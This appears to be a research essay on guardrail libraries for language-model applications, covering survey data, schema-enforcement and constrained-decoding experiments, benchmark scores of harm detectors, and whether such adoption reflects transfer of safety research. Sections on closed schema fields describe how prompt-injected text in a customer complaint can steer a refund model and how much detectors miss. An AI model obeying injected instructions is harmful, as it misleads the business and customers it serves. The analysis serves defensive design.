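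Teams with systems in production seem to like doing this work themselves. Of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their agents in-house with direct calls to a model. They wanted flexibility and fewer dependencies, and some companies' security policies banned certain outside packages. Those answers concern frameworks for building agents, and a team that avoids LangChain could still install Guardrails AI, though the same objections would apply to it. Building in-house was less common in the public survey, where about 61% of respondents used an outside framework.

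The most common need among teams may not be the most common use of guardrail libraries. Suppose that, of 100 teams, 80 need structured output and 20 need a harm check. If 5% of the first group install a guardrail library for structure and 40% of the second group install one for harm checking, then 4 teams use a library for structure and 8 use one for harm checking, even though four times as many teams need structure.

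Nobody has measured those two percentages. The first is probably small, since a provider's setting or a few lines of Pydantic are enough. The second could well be larger, because a developer can't write a decent detector for abusive language in an afternoon, although model providers offer moderation services too.

Output format largely dropped off developers' lists of problems between 2023 and 2025. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that only 5% of engineering leaders named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge. Tool calling, also known as function calling, depends on structured output. Cleanlab, which sells software for making AI answers more reliable, takes the low figure as a sign that most agents are still too simple to run into the problem. It could equally mean that model providers had solved much of the problem by then. If so, developers still need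 structured output as much as ever but have stopped complaining about it, and surveys of current problems will understate the need.

### What "guardrails" means in a survey

The 2026 surveys that ask developers about guardrails by name all appear to come from vendors, and each uses the word differently.

Sinch, which sells infrastructure for business messaging, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers responsible for their companies' AI communications. They came from ten countries and six industries, according to Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026). Sinch asked how their engineering teams divided their time between improving the agent and "building guardrails and safety controls (rate limiting, PII masking, retry logic)". According to Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026), 49% said the split was even, 35% said their teams spent most of their time on guardrails, and 14% said most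 of it went to the agent.

Only one of the three examples in the brackets, the masking of personal data, is plainly a harm check. Rate limiting caps the number of requests, which can stop an attacker or just keep a server from overloading. Retry logic tries again after a failure, which may be as minor as a missing brace. If the kettle shop's developers spent half their week on retries and never dealt with personal data, they would still count among the 84% who spend at least half their time on guardrails.

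Elsewhere, Sinch describes the same 84% as spending that time on "safety infrastructure", which relabels retry logic as safety work. The company also argues that communications infrastructure should handle much of this work, so a large number helps its case.

Caylent, a cloud services company, commissioned a survey of 200 senior leaders at large organizations in the US and Canada. *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 83% considered guardrails equally or more important than model intelligence for speeding up adoption. The announcement doesn't include the question's wording or define "guardrails." The survey was about agents that change live systems on their own, and Caylent's chief technology officer discusses how much latitude to give an agent and how every action gets approved, so respondents could easily have taken "guardrails" to mean an approval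 button. The 83% figure also doesn't separate leaders who thought guardrails mattered more from those who thought they mattered equally.

The earlier vendor surveys aren't much more precise. LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024) reports that most companies used guardrails to keep agents "from veering off course", and it treats tracing, testing and restricted permissions as separate controls. In August 2025, Cleanlab surveyed 95 professionals with agents in production. It reports in its summary that fewer than a third of teams were satisfied with their "observability and guardrail solutions". (Observability tools record what an agent did.) Further down, it gives the same result for "observability and evaluations", replacing guardrails with tests.

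Researchers also use the word "guardrail" differently. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of writing on AI-assisted programming, the section on governance and guardrails draws on 167 sources. The safeguards they mention most are validation and testing pipelines (72%) and human review (69%). *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) uses "symbolic guardrails" for rules that reject a forbidden action, such as a refund on a non-refundable flight. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for content guardrails that stop harmful text and prompt injection, and treats controls on what a system may execute as a separate layer. Pan and colleagues often use "guardrails" to mean instructions that have piled up in a long prompt.

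| Source | What counts as a guardrail | At the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sinch | Rate limits, masking of personal data, retries | Asking again after a missing brace |
| *Vibe Coding in Software Development* | Testing, human review, sandboxes | A colleague reads the refund code before release |
| *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* | Rules that reject forbidden actions | No refund on a kettle bought three years ago |
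| *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* | Filters for harmful text and attacks | Blocking an insult in the note |
| Pan and colleagues | Instructions in a long prompt | "Never promise more than $500" |

A company could do all five without installing a guardrail library. A finding that most firms "use guardrails" therefore doesn't show whether they filter content, validate JSON or require a manager's approval.

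### Regulated firms and public chatbots

Arguably, the people who pay for guardrails are mostly worried about harm. Regulated firms, such as banks and hospitals, and companies with public chatbots may be a minority of developers but a large share of the customers for safety products.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in late 2025, about half of them from organizations with fewer than 100 people. Quality was the most common barrier to getting agents into production, at 32%, followed by latency at 20%. Among organizations with more than 2,000 employees, security was second, at 24.9%. Cleanlab found that 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. If its 95 respondents split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on that 26-point gap is about 17 points, so the difference is probably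 real.

The evidence on customer-facing agents is stronger still, if one trusts the vendor. Sinch reports that 29% of retailers had withdrawn an agent because of a data leak and 22% because of hallucinations. Retailers therefore cited data leaks, which are a harm, more often than hallucinations, which are a quality failure. Sinch doesn't mention broken formatting.

Quality ranked first even at the large organizations in LangChain's survey. In written answers, respondents at organizations with more than 10,000 employees singled out hallucinations and inconsistent outputs as the hardest part of ensuring quality. LangChain's definition of quality includes keeping to policy guidelines, so some respondents who chose it may have been worried about harm. But the definition also covers accuracy, relevance and tone, which are mostly unrelated to harm.

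A bigger weakness is the assumption that a firm worried about harm will buy a guardrail library. The regulated firms Cleanlab studied were planning approvals, which need only a reviewer and a way to record the decision. In LangChain's 2024 survey, large enterprises relied heavily on read-only permissions. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, the teams with external users fixed the order of the agent's actions, limited which documents it could search and required human approval at critical steps. A regulated firm can be very worried about harm and still spend its whole budget on measures like these.

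The opposing case is therefore convincing about what such firms fear, but it doesn't establish what they install. It most weakens the claim that guardrail libraries are used mainly to check format. If banks and public chatbots make up much of the libraries' user base, harm checks could be the most common use. The broader claim that most use is about making an application work is easier to defend, because it also covers hallucination and relevance checks.

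A short survey could settle much of this if it avoided the word "guardrails" and instead asked developers which of a list of named packages runs in their live application, which checks they have turned on, and what the last output that failed a check looked like. The last question matters most, since developers may describe a library as a safety measure because that is how their company justified installing it, but they will probably remember whether the most recent failure was a leaked address or a missing order number.

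## Experiments on what schema enforcement achieves

A developer who adds a schema to the kettle shop's refund assistant expects the payment program to receive records it can read. Readable records can still be incorrect or unsafe. Since 2024, researchers have measured readability and correctness in some detail. None of the schema experiments described here measured harm, so the case for schemas as a security measure rests on reasoning. The closest measurements come from tests of dedicated harm checks.

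### Do the outputs become valid?

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested the kind of retry loop that Guardrails AI and Instructor use. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions in three steps. They listed the people, places and organizations in the question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer with a confidence score. Each step had its own Pydantic schema in the prompt, with length limits, lists of permitted values and a pattern for identifiers. If a reply failed validation, the program asked again with the error message, up to three times.

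The failure rate per attempt ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all 3,997 attempts, the rate was 28.2%, but Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and the other eight models together failed on 9.3% of their attempts. The table lists the visible fault in each failure.

| Fault | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a Markdown code block | 681 | 60.5% |
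| Wrong length | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier doesn't match its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Other | 18 | 1.6% |

Broken JSON, like the refund with the missing brace, hardly occurred. Only one failure got that label, and the reply in question was empty.

The most common fault was wrapping the output in a Markdown code block, the formatting that makes a chat window display text as code. Guardrails AI's parser strips code blocks before validating. But when Verma removed them and validated the contents, only 48.0% passed. The rest had a second fault, nearly always a text that was too long. A library that strips code blocks would have cut the overall failure rate from 28.2% to about 20%.

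Retries fixed most of what remained. Of 973 three-step runs, 948 finished with valid output at every step, and the eight models other than Haiku finished 806 of 807. Haiku finished 142 of 166, using 9.36 attempts per completed run instead of the minimum of three. Its failures clustered, with the same field breaking its length limit on every attempt in all 24 unfinished runs. The error messages didn't help much. While the JSON was still in a code block, the message reported only that the JSON was unreadable, so in 23 of the 24 cases the model received the length error just once before its retries ran out. Verma never retried without an error message, so the study doesn't show how much the messages helped beyond simply trying again.

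Some of these failures are better blamed on the schema. One model returned the sensible identifier `888_7th_avenue` for an entity named after a street address, but the schema required identifiers to start with a letter. When Verma checked the same stored replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against looser length limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compares six Python implementations of five business tasks, such as extracting fields from invoices and routing support requests, all running on GPT-4o mini. Five used a library or framework, and the sixth used only the model provider's SDK. All six requested structured output and used the same schemas. PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy produced valid output at least 99.8% of the time. Agno and the plain SDK each did so 38.8% of the time, and CrewAI 32.8%.

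This gap probably has little to do with the libraries. In a smaller test with 25 inputs, the plain SDK produced valid output every time without a retry, and Shapiro and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the main test, which ran each input three times, the SDK's rate was 33.3% on three of the five tasks. A technical fault that spoiled two of the three rounds could explain that rate, but this is a guess. The high scores show that a schema setting followed by Pydantic validation can make nearly every output valid on ordinary business records, even with a model from 2024.

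Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens as the model writes, should do even better, but only for schemas the software can handle. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real projects and tested six constrained decoding engines. It recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of those led to valid output. The table shows both figures for four of the engines, and the result for a model with no engine.

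| Engine | Function calls: accepted / valid | 10 to 30 fields: accepted / valid | 100 to 500 fields: accepted / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 90% | – / 65% | – / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 90% / 86% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 91% / 79% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 86% / 59% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 30% / 29% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model and the others ran with a small Llama model, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI evidently chose to reject any schema it couldn't enforce reliably, while the open engines accepted more schemas and failed more often. Guidance did best among the open engines on most collections, but that ranking calls for some caution because the Guidance project hosts the benchmark's code.

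An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues ran the official test suite for JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. In 38 of the suite's 45 feature categories, the XGrammar engine allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. A developer who uses such an engine still needs to validate the finished record.

These limits rarely matter for a small application. The refund record has four fields, and Geng and colleagues excluded schemas with fewer than ten fields from their experiments because they were too easy. Providers have also improved since. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), GPT-5.6 followed 98.8% of 2,761 schemas through OpenAI's schema setting, even with the strict option off, and only 3 of its calls fell back to a plain request for JSON. The same test recorded 245 genuine schema rejections, nearly all of which must have come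 from the other provider's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common cause was a schema too large or complicated to compile.

### Are valid outputs correct?

A record can match the schema and still contain a wrong value, such as a refund of $43.50 instead of $34.50. More worryingly, researchers reported in 2024 that asking for a format can itself make a model's answers worse.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, had five models answer the same tasks in ordinary language and in formats such as JSON. On reasoning tasks, scores generally fell as the format rules became stricter. Claude 3 Haiku got 87% of a set of school maths problems right when the prompt just asked for JSON, but 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. On classification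 tasks, stricter formats often raised scores. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors. This may help the shop, since choosing "damaged" from a list of three reasons is a classification task.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt attributes the original study's result to its prompts. He writes for .txt, which develops structured generation and so has a stake in the result. One prompt contained the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran three reasoning tasks with the same Llama model and better prompts, and structure raised the scores by 1 to 4 percentage points. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) agreed that the original study had major flaws and found the rebuttal compelling, though his title keeps the original warning. Geng and colleagues later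 used Kurt's prompts with a newer Llama model and found that four constrained decoding engines matched or beat free text on all three tasks, by up to 4 points.

Formats can still reduce accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on harder tasks, including competition maths and graduate-level science. All six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) lost accuracy on average when asked for a format. The request itself lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the request.

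*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 200 school maths problems, asking three open models for JSON did little harm, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on problems from the same collection and found that enforcement helped. The two results differ by more than 25 points, so the effect of constrained decoding isn't fixed for a given model and must depend heavily on the schema and prompt. Geng's schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, and if the later test left less room to reason, that could explain much of the gap.

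*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) supports this explanation. The JSON version of each maths problem required a long record, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. On easy problems, this format made no significant difference to the accuracy of any of the four models tested. On hard ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. A prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose lowered Haiku's accuracy by only 8 points, so the longer instructions explain a small part of its loss. Much of the rest came from Haiku reaching its token limit before finishing the record, but GPT-4o mini did just as badly with four times the limit.

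Results like Haiku's collapse depend on the schema, since Lee and colleagues found no loss when the same model solved competition maths problems in JSON. How a developer passes the schema also matters. With GPT-4o mini, Fan measured 60% accuracy in free text, 51% in a JSON mode with no required fields, and 10% when the program forced the model to reply through a function call. The forced model filled in the arguments without reasoning first. Guardrails AI offers function calling as one way to pass a schema, so a developer could choose it without realising that it can reduce accuracy.

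Fan, like Lee and colleagues, recommends letting the model work out the answer freely and putting it into the format afterwards. In Fan's test this brought Haiku back to 82%. Even the strongest models may need this approach on difficult work. Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on a set of 133 competition problems, although the difference is only seven problems.

#### Errors that a parser can't see

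The clearest measurements comparing validity with correctness come from models small enough to run on a phone. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema during generation. One experiment tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on short puzzles. Another asked one of those models to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry.

| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
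|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Puzzles: correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Puzzles: valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Calendar: valid output | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Calendar: correct entry | 91.5% | 48.0% |

On the puzzles, enforcement made less difference to the program receiving the answers than the drop in correct answers suggests, because many of the correct answers in the "requested" column came in a form that the program couldn't use. The share of answers that were both usable and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. Enforcement changed the kind of failure from malformed replies, which trigger an error and another attempt, to valid but wrong answers, which the program accepts.

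The calendar result is worse because the output was already valid, so enforcement gained nothing. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the wrong duration. In one, the user asked for 30 minutes with Leo and the model booked 180. A range check might have caught that if the developer had set a limit below three hours. The 43-point loss is not a reliable estimate for current frontier models, because one of the three puzzle models gained accuracy from enforcement and larger models have more spare capacity.

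Larger models still often put wrong values in valid output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for getting the values right was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. If the refund's order number, amount and reason each had an independent 83% chance of being right, all three would be right in only 57% of records. A short complaint about a kettle is probably easier than the benchmark's texts, but even small error rates build up quickly across a record.

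Shapiro and colleagues also found a gap between validity and task performance. Their automatic scoring flagged 1,290 of 3,691 valid outputs (35%) as falling short on the task. For extracting data from documents, it flagged 642 of 1,194 (54%). The threshold was strict, since one wrong field could be enough for a flag, and no human has reviewed the flagged outputs. Even so, a developer who tracks only the validity rate would miss all of them.

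Schema enforcement therefore works well for what Guardrails AI's first users wanted, but much less well for making output reliable in general.

### Can a schema prevent harm?

The refund schema accepts any text in the note, including an insult or another customer's home address. Limiting the note to 200 characters or banning certain symbols would prevent neither. Shapiro and colleagues say that schema validation does not address prompt injection, data leaks or unauthorized actions.

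The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, lists "improper output handling" among the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. The term means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks. This is risky because a web page or database may treat the text as instructions. Validating the output first is part of the standard defence, so on this view, a developer who restricts a field to three permitted words has installed a security control.

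The argument is strongest if one assumes the worst about the model. Suppose that a complaint contains injected text and that the model obeys it completely. Suppose also that the shop has removed the note and requires amounts in whole cents, which the schema shown earlier does not. The model can then choose among 100,000 order numbers, 50,001 amounts and 3 reasons. That makes about 15 billion possible records, which sounds like a lot, but it amounts to very little information:

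log₂(100,000 × 50,001 × 3) ≈ 34 bits

Thirty-four bits is about as much information as five typed characters. The injected text can influence which refund the model requests, but it can't make the model send the payment program a command, a web link or a page of customer records. If the shop restores a single open field, a note of up to 200 characters with 95 possible characters in each position, the capacity rises 40-fold to about 1,350 bits, which undoes nearly all of the restriction.

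A closed field also offers a guarantee that no classifier can match. If the program enforces a list of three allowed words, no other word can appear in the field, however the attacker phrases the request. A toxicity or injection detector estimates whether a text is bad, so some bad texts will get past it. Closed fields also help when a safety check relies on a model's answer, as in STORM and Gemini CLI.

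This protection matters most when the next program is powerful or is itself a language model. A model that receives only the word "damaged" receives no injected instructions, but copying a customer's complaint into a free-text field passes along any instructions injected into it.

#### Where the protection stops

Free text is hard to avoid because the shop wants to apologise to its customers, and few would accept an apology chosen from a fixed list. The accuracy experiments give another reason to keep an open field, since models often do better when they can reason before they answer. A developer can let the model reason freely, then discard the reasoning and pass only the closed fields to the payment program. Injected text can still distort the reasoning and therefore the amount, but the text itself can't reach the payment program.

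A closed record can still do harm. A $500 refund on a $34.50 kettle satisfies every rule in the schema, and it is all a dishonest customer needs. A wrong five-digit order number can send money to the wrong person. Counting bits measures how much information an attacker can send through the record, but a harmful decision may need only one bit, such as yes instead of no.

To prevent these actions, the shop has to check each record against facts outside it. A rule could reject any refund above the price paid, or a clerk could approve large amounts. A developer can write such a rule as a Pydantic validator, but the validator then checks whether the refund is justified, not just whether the record has the right form. OWASP also lists these problems separately, with one entry for prompt injection and another for "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires.

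The size of the security benefit is still unknown, but an experiment to measure it would be simple. A researcher could send the same complaints, some with injected text, through a refund assistant that returns free text, one that returns only closed fields, and one that returns closed fields plus a note, then count the harmful messages and wrong payments from each. If closed fields stopped the harmful messages but left the wrong payments unchanged, that would confirm the reasoning above and quantify the benefit.

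### How reliable are dedicated harm checks?

Guardrail libraries also check for harm in text that a schema leaves open, but tests of these checks give much less reassuring results than tests of format checks. *Is It Responsible?* (dos Santos Neto, Kassab and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM Guard, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service on two sets of toxic and offensive text. The products reached over 90% accuracy on one set but did worse on other measures, and the researchers concluded that toxic or dangerous content could still reach a chatbot's users.

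A filter can have high accuracy and still protect poorly. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 notes were insulting, a filter that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, because it would classify the other 950 correctly. The shop needs to know the detection rate, which is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it blocks.

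*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that covers Guardrails AI, but it was written entirely by employees of Enkrypt AI, a competitor that included its own guardrails in the test. They also helped compile three of the five sets of attack prompts. The paper reports an F1 score for each product, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of harmful prompts caught and has a maximum of 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for some of the products.

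| Product | Attack prompts | Prompts meant to be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | 0.600 to 0.819 | 0.620 to 0.920 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.840 to 0.978 | 0.640 to 0.986 |
| Llama Guard | 0.494 to 0.897 | 0.860 to 0.995 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.432 to 0.835 | 0.863 to 0.998 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.843 to 1.000 | 0.864 to 0.993 |

Enkrypt AI's service got its perfect score on one of those three attack sets. But NeMo Guardrails beat it on two other sets, including another of the three, so the test wasn't simply an advertisement. Guardrails AI also appears in the results as one product, although its performance depends on which validators a developer installs. Different validators could have scored much better or worse.

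Kuamr and colleagues don't report detection and false-alarm rates separately, but a rough conversion is possible. If every prompt in a set is harmful, there can be no false alarms in it, and the F1 score depends only on the detection rate *r*:

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*), so *r* = F1 / (2 − F1)

On that assumption, Guardrails AI's lowest score, 0.600 on a set called SAGE, means it caught about 43% of the attacks. NeMo Guardrails scored 0.978 on the same set, which means it caught about 96%. The same formula works for a set in which every prompt is harmless, with *r* as the share that the product lets through. On NoRobots, a collection of ordinary requests, Guardrails AI scored 0.907, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 17%, and NeMo Guardrails scored 0.986, which implies a rate of about 3%. These rates would change if some of the sets mix harmful and harmless prompts.

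False alarms quickly outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 complaints contained an attack and the converted rates applied, Guardrails AI would catch about 4 of the attacks and block about 168 honest customers. NeMo Guardrails would catch nearly all 10 but still block about 27. Both products might do better in practice, because real complaints about kettles are probably easier to judge than a researcher's test prompts.

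Harm checks have a harder task than format checks, so comparing their results doesn't show which are better made. A few lines of code can determine exactly whether a text parses as JSON, while people disagree about whether a joke is an insult. For the apology note, the realistic alternative to an imperfect harm check is no check. Even a detector that catches only half of the insults is an improvement, as long as the shop can afford to have a clerk read the apologies it stops by mistake.

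## What guardrail adoption says about the transfer of safety research

Suppose that somebody in AI safety research invents a better way to detect insults. Before the invention can spare one of the kettle shop's customers an abusive apology, it has to pass along a chain with five links:

1. **Origin:** the method comes from safety research.
2. **Packaging:** somebody turns it into software that other developers can use.
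3. **Installation:** the shop's developer installs that software.
4. **Activation:** the developer switches the check on in the live application.
5. **Effect:** the check changes what happens, for example by stopping an insult that would have gone out.

Safety research transfers only when all five conditions hold. A shop that installs Guardrails AI only to keep refunds under $500 is running a number comparison, which doesn't depend on safety research. If the developer installs the Llama Guard validator but never attaches it to a guard, the method never runs. If the failure action is set to `noop`, the check logs an insult but the customer still reads it. Even a check that blocks insults has no effect in a year when the model writes none.

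The usual adoption figures each cover one link at most.

| Figure | Link it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validators in a catalogue | Packaging | Whether anyone installs them |
| Downloads | Installation, roughly | Which checks run, if any |
| Validators in public source code | Activation, in part | Whether the application is live |
| Firms that "use guardrails" | Unclear | Whether they mean a library at all |
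| Detection rate on test prompts | Effect, under test conditions | How often real traffic contains such harm |

None of these figures measures origin. To find that out, somebody has to read a check's documentation and the research behind it.

Salaudeen and colleagues, cited in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), argue that a benchmark score's validity depends on the claim it supports, and that broader claims need stronger evidence. This applies equally to download counts, which are decent evidence that people install a package but very weak evidence that safety research is protecting anyone.

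### Where the methods came from

Schema enforcement comes from ordinary computer science. Programming languages have types, which let a compiler reject a program that multiplies a name by a date. Databases and web forms validate data, so a booking site rejects the 31st of February. Compilers use formal grammars, which date from the 1950s, to check whether a program is well formed.

Constrained text generation brought these ideas to language models. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* cites work from 2017 and 2018 on restricting a model to text that meets lexical or structural constraints, and then Outlines, a constrained decoding library that Willard and Louf described in 2023. Developers can build or use a tool that keeps an order number to five digits without holding any view about harm.

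Unlike validators that check syntax, Llama Guard started from a list of harms. Its verdicts are less reliable than syntax checks because, as Dong and colleagues point out, they depend on how well the model understands the harm categories. But a company that turns on the Llama Guard validator is using a product of safety research in its software.

Many other harm checks use ordinary programming techniques. According to their descriptions on PyPI, `secrets-present` matches text against common patterns for access keys, and `detect-system-prompt-leakage` uses fuzzy string matching to see whether a reply repeats the developer's hidden instructions. Both prevent harm, and a security engineer could have written either without reading any AI safety research. Of the catalogue's 18 clear harm checks, only the wrappers for Llama Guard and for ShieldGemma, Google's equivalent, name a model built to classify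 unsafe content. Some of the rest may draw on safety research without mentioning it.

### A thousand deployments

In an invented example, 1,000 live applications run a guardrail library. Developers have switched on a harm check in 400 of them. In 200 of those, the check comes from safety research, and in 100 of those 200, it blocks a bad output instead of just logging it. A report of "1,000 deployments" would be accurate, but a method from safety research could stop a bad output in only 100 of them.

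Now vary the share with a harm check switched on and keep the other two at a half.

| Applications with a harm check on | Applications where a method from safety research blocks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 80% | 200 |

The result is a product, so doubling any one share doubles it. The unknown with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. Little is known about which checks developers turn on, so a range of 10% to 80% for activation seems fair, and the result varies eightfold across that range. If the share that block is between 25% and 75%, the result varies only threefold, from 50 to 150.

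The share that comes from safety research is as uncertain as activation, but the uncertainty is about which harm checks to count. If developers used all 18 harm checks equally often and only the two wrappers counted, the share would be 11% and the result 22. If every harm check counted, the result would be 200. An analyst can narrow that range by choosing and publishing a rule for what counts and reading about the 18 packages. The analyst can't learn from reading how many applications have a harm check switched on, so that figure is the most worth measuring.

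The shares also have to be measured specifically for checks that come from safety research. Suppose 200 of 400 harm checks come from safety research, and a survey finds that half of the 400 block. Developers may trust a pattern match for access keys enough to let it block, but set a classifier to log because it raises too many false alarms. If 80% of the 200 ordinary checks block and 20% of the 200 from safety research do, the overall share is still half (160 + 40 out of 400). But methods from safety research block in 40 applications, not the 100 that the overall share would suggest.

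Even if 100 applications run blocking checks, those checks may not have changed anything in all of them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often the risky request occurs in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic content, and such requests made up 0.14% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. That gives 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 7 unrefused requests in every 100,000. If the kettle shop handled 1,000 messages a week from similar users, a perfect filter for this content would block a request the model hadn't refused three or four times a year. Complaints about kettles differ from general chat, so the shop's rate may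 be different, and one leaked address might matter more than all of those requests.

### Whether formatting should count

The 600 applications without a harm check are the disputed part of the total. Many of them presumably check only format, and whether they count as a success for safety research depends on what the field includes.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Their examples include content filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They don't say how to classify guardrail libraries, but their definition seems to exclude schema enforcement, which people developed to make output follow a set format. They also argue that a looser definition would admit projects that don't aim to prevent or reduce harm, and that it is hard to see what would then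 unite the field. Dong and colleagues similarly leave accuracy out of their requirements for guardrails because it is arguably the model's responsibility, but they include hallucination and admit that the division isn't clear-cut.

A blanket exclusion looks too strict because a developer's purpose can differ from the inventor's. A shop that uses a schema to keep free text out of its payment program, so that an attacker can't slip instructions through, is using it to prevent harm. A count of safety practices should include that shop, but a count of transfer should include it only if the idea of using schemas as a defence came from research aimed at preventing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow that one piece of work can belong to several fields.

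Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives a stronger reason to distinguish reliability from safety. Drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help somebody persecute a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying stays safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Similarly, the kettle shop could produce valid JSON that pays the wrong customer. It could also produce broken JSON all day without harming anyone because a clerk handles the failures.

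Dobbe's argument, however, applies more broadly than those who favor exclusion might want. He holds that safety is a property of a whole system, including its staff and procedures, and that software added to filter a model's outputs can't support a claim of safety by itself. On his view, the 100 applications with blocking checks aren't necessarily safer either.

#### Reliability as part of safety

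Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) come closest to the inclusive view in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and argue that AI safety extends the older practice of making technology safe. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or corrupted images. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh liken work on robustness and accuracy to reliability engineering, a comparison that extends easily to the claim that a program is safer if it always gets a readable refund record.

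The selection rule makes that step harder. It excluded any paper whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, so even this broad view of the field depends on what researchers said they were trying to do. A paper on faster JSON generation that never mentioned safety would presumably have been excluded.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Reliability means performing as required without failure, and NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. Safety means not endangering "human life, health, property, or the environment". The list therefore supports the claim that a schema makes a refund program more trustworthy, which is weaker than the claim that it makes the program safer. A range check might still qualify as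 a safety measure where a check for a missing brace would not, because the definition includes property and a $3,450 refund on a $34.50 kettle costs the shop money. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They define it narrowly, as limits on how bad a failure can get. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophic failures in a system that behaves well 99% of the time. They also object that accuracy scores don't distinguish a harmless formatting error from deleting files. A combined count of format checks and harm checks would have the same fault.

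A bigger problem with the inclusive view is that the methods came from compilers and databases. Treating reliability as part of safety, and every schema as a safety measure, would raise the number of applications with a safety measure, perhaps to all 1,000, but not the number that use a method from safety research.

#### Formatting as a first step

A more practical argument for counting format users is that they may later add harm checks. Once a team has a guard around its model, adding a toxicity check takes one more validator on a field, and the code for handling failures is already there. This argument applies whether or not format checks themselves count as safety.

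A guard makes a harm check quicker to install, but a company using one must still run a classifier, accept the delay and deal with customers whose harmless messages the check blocks. These burdens probably matter more than the few lines of code the guard saves, and they grew for some checks when Guardrails AI stopped hosting the models those checks use.

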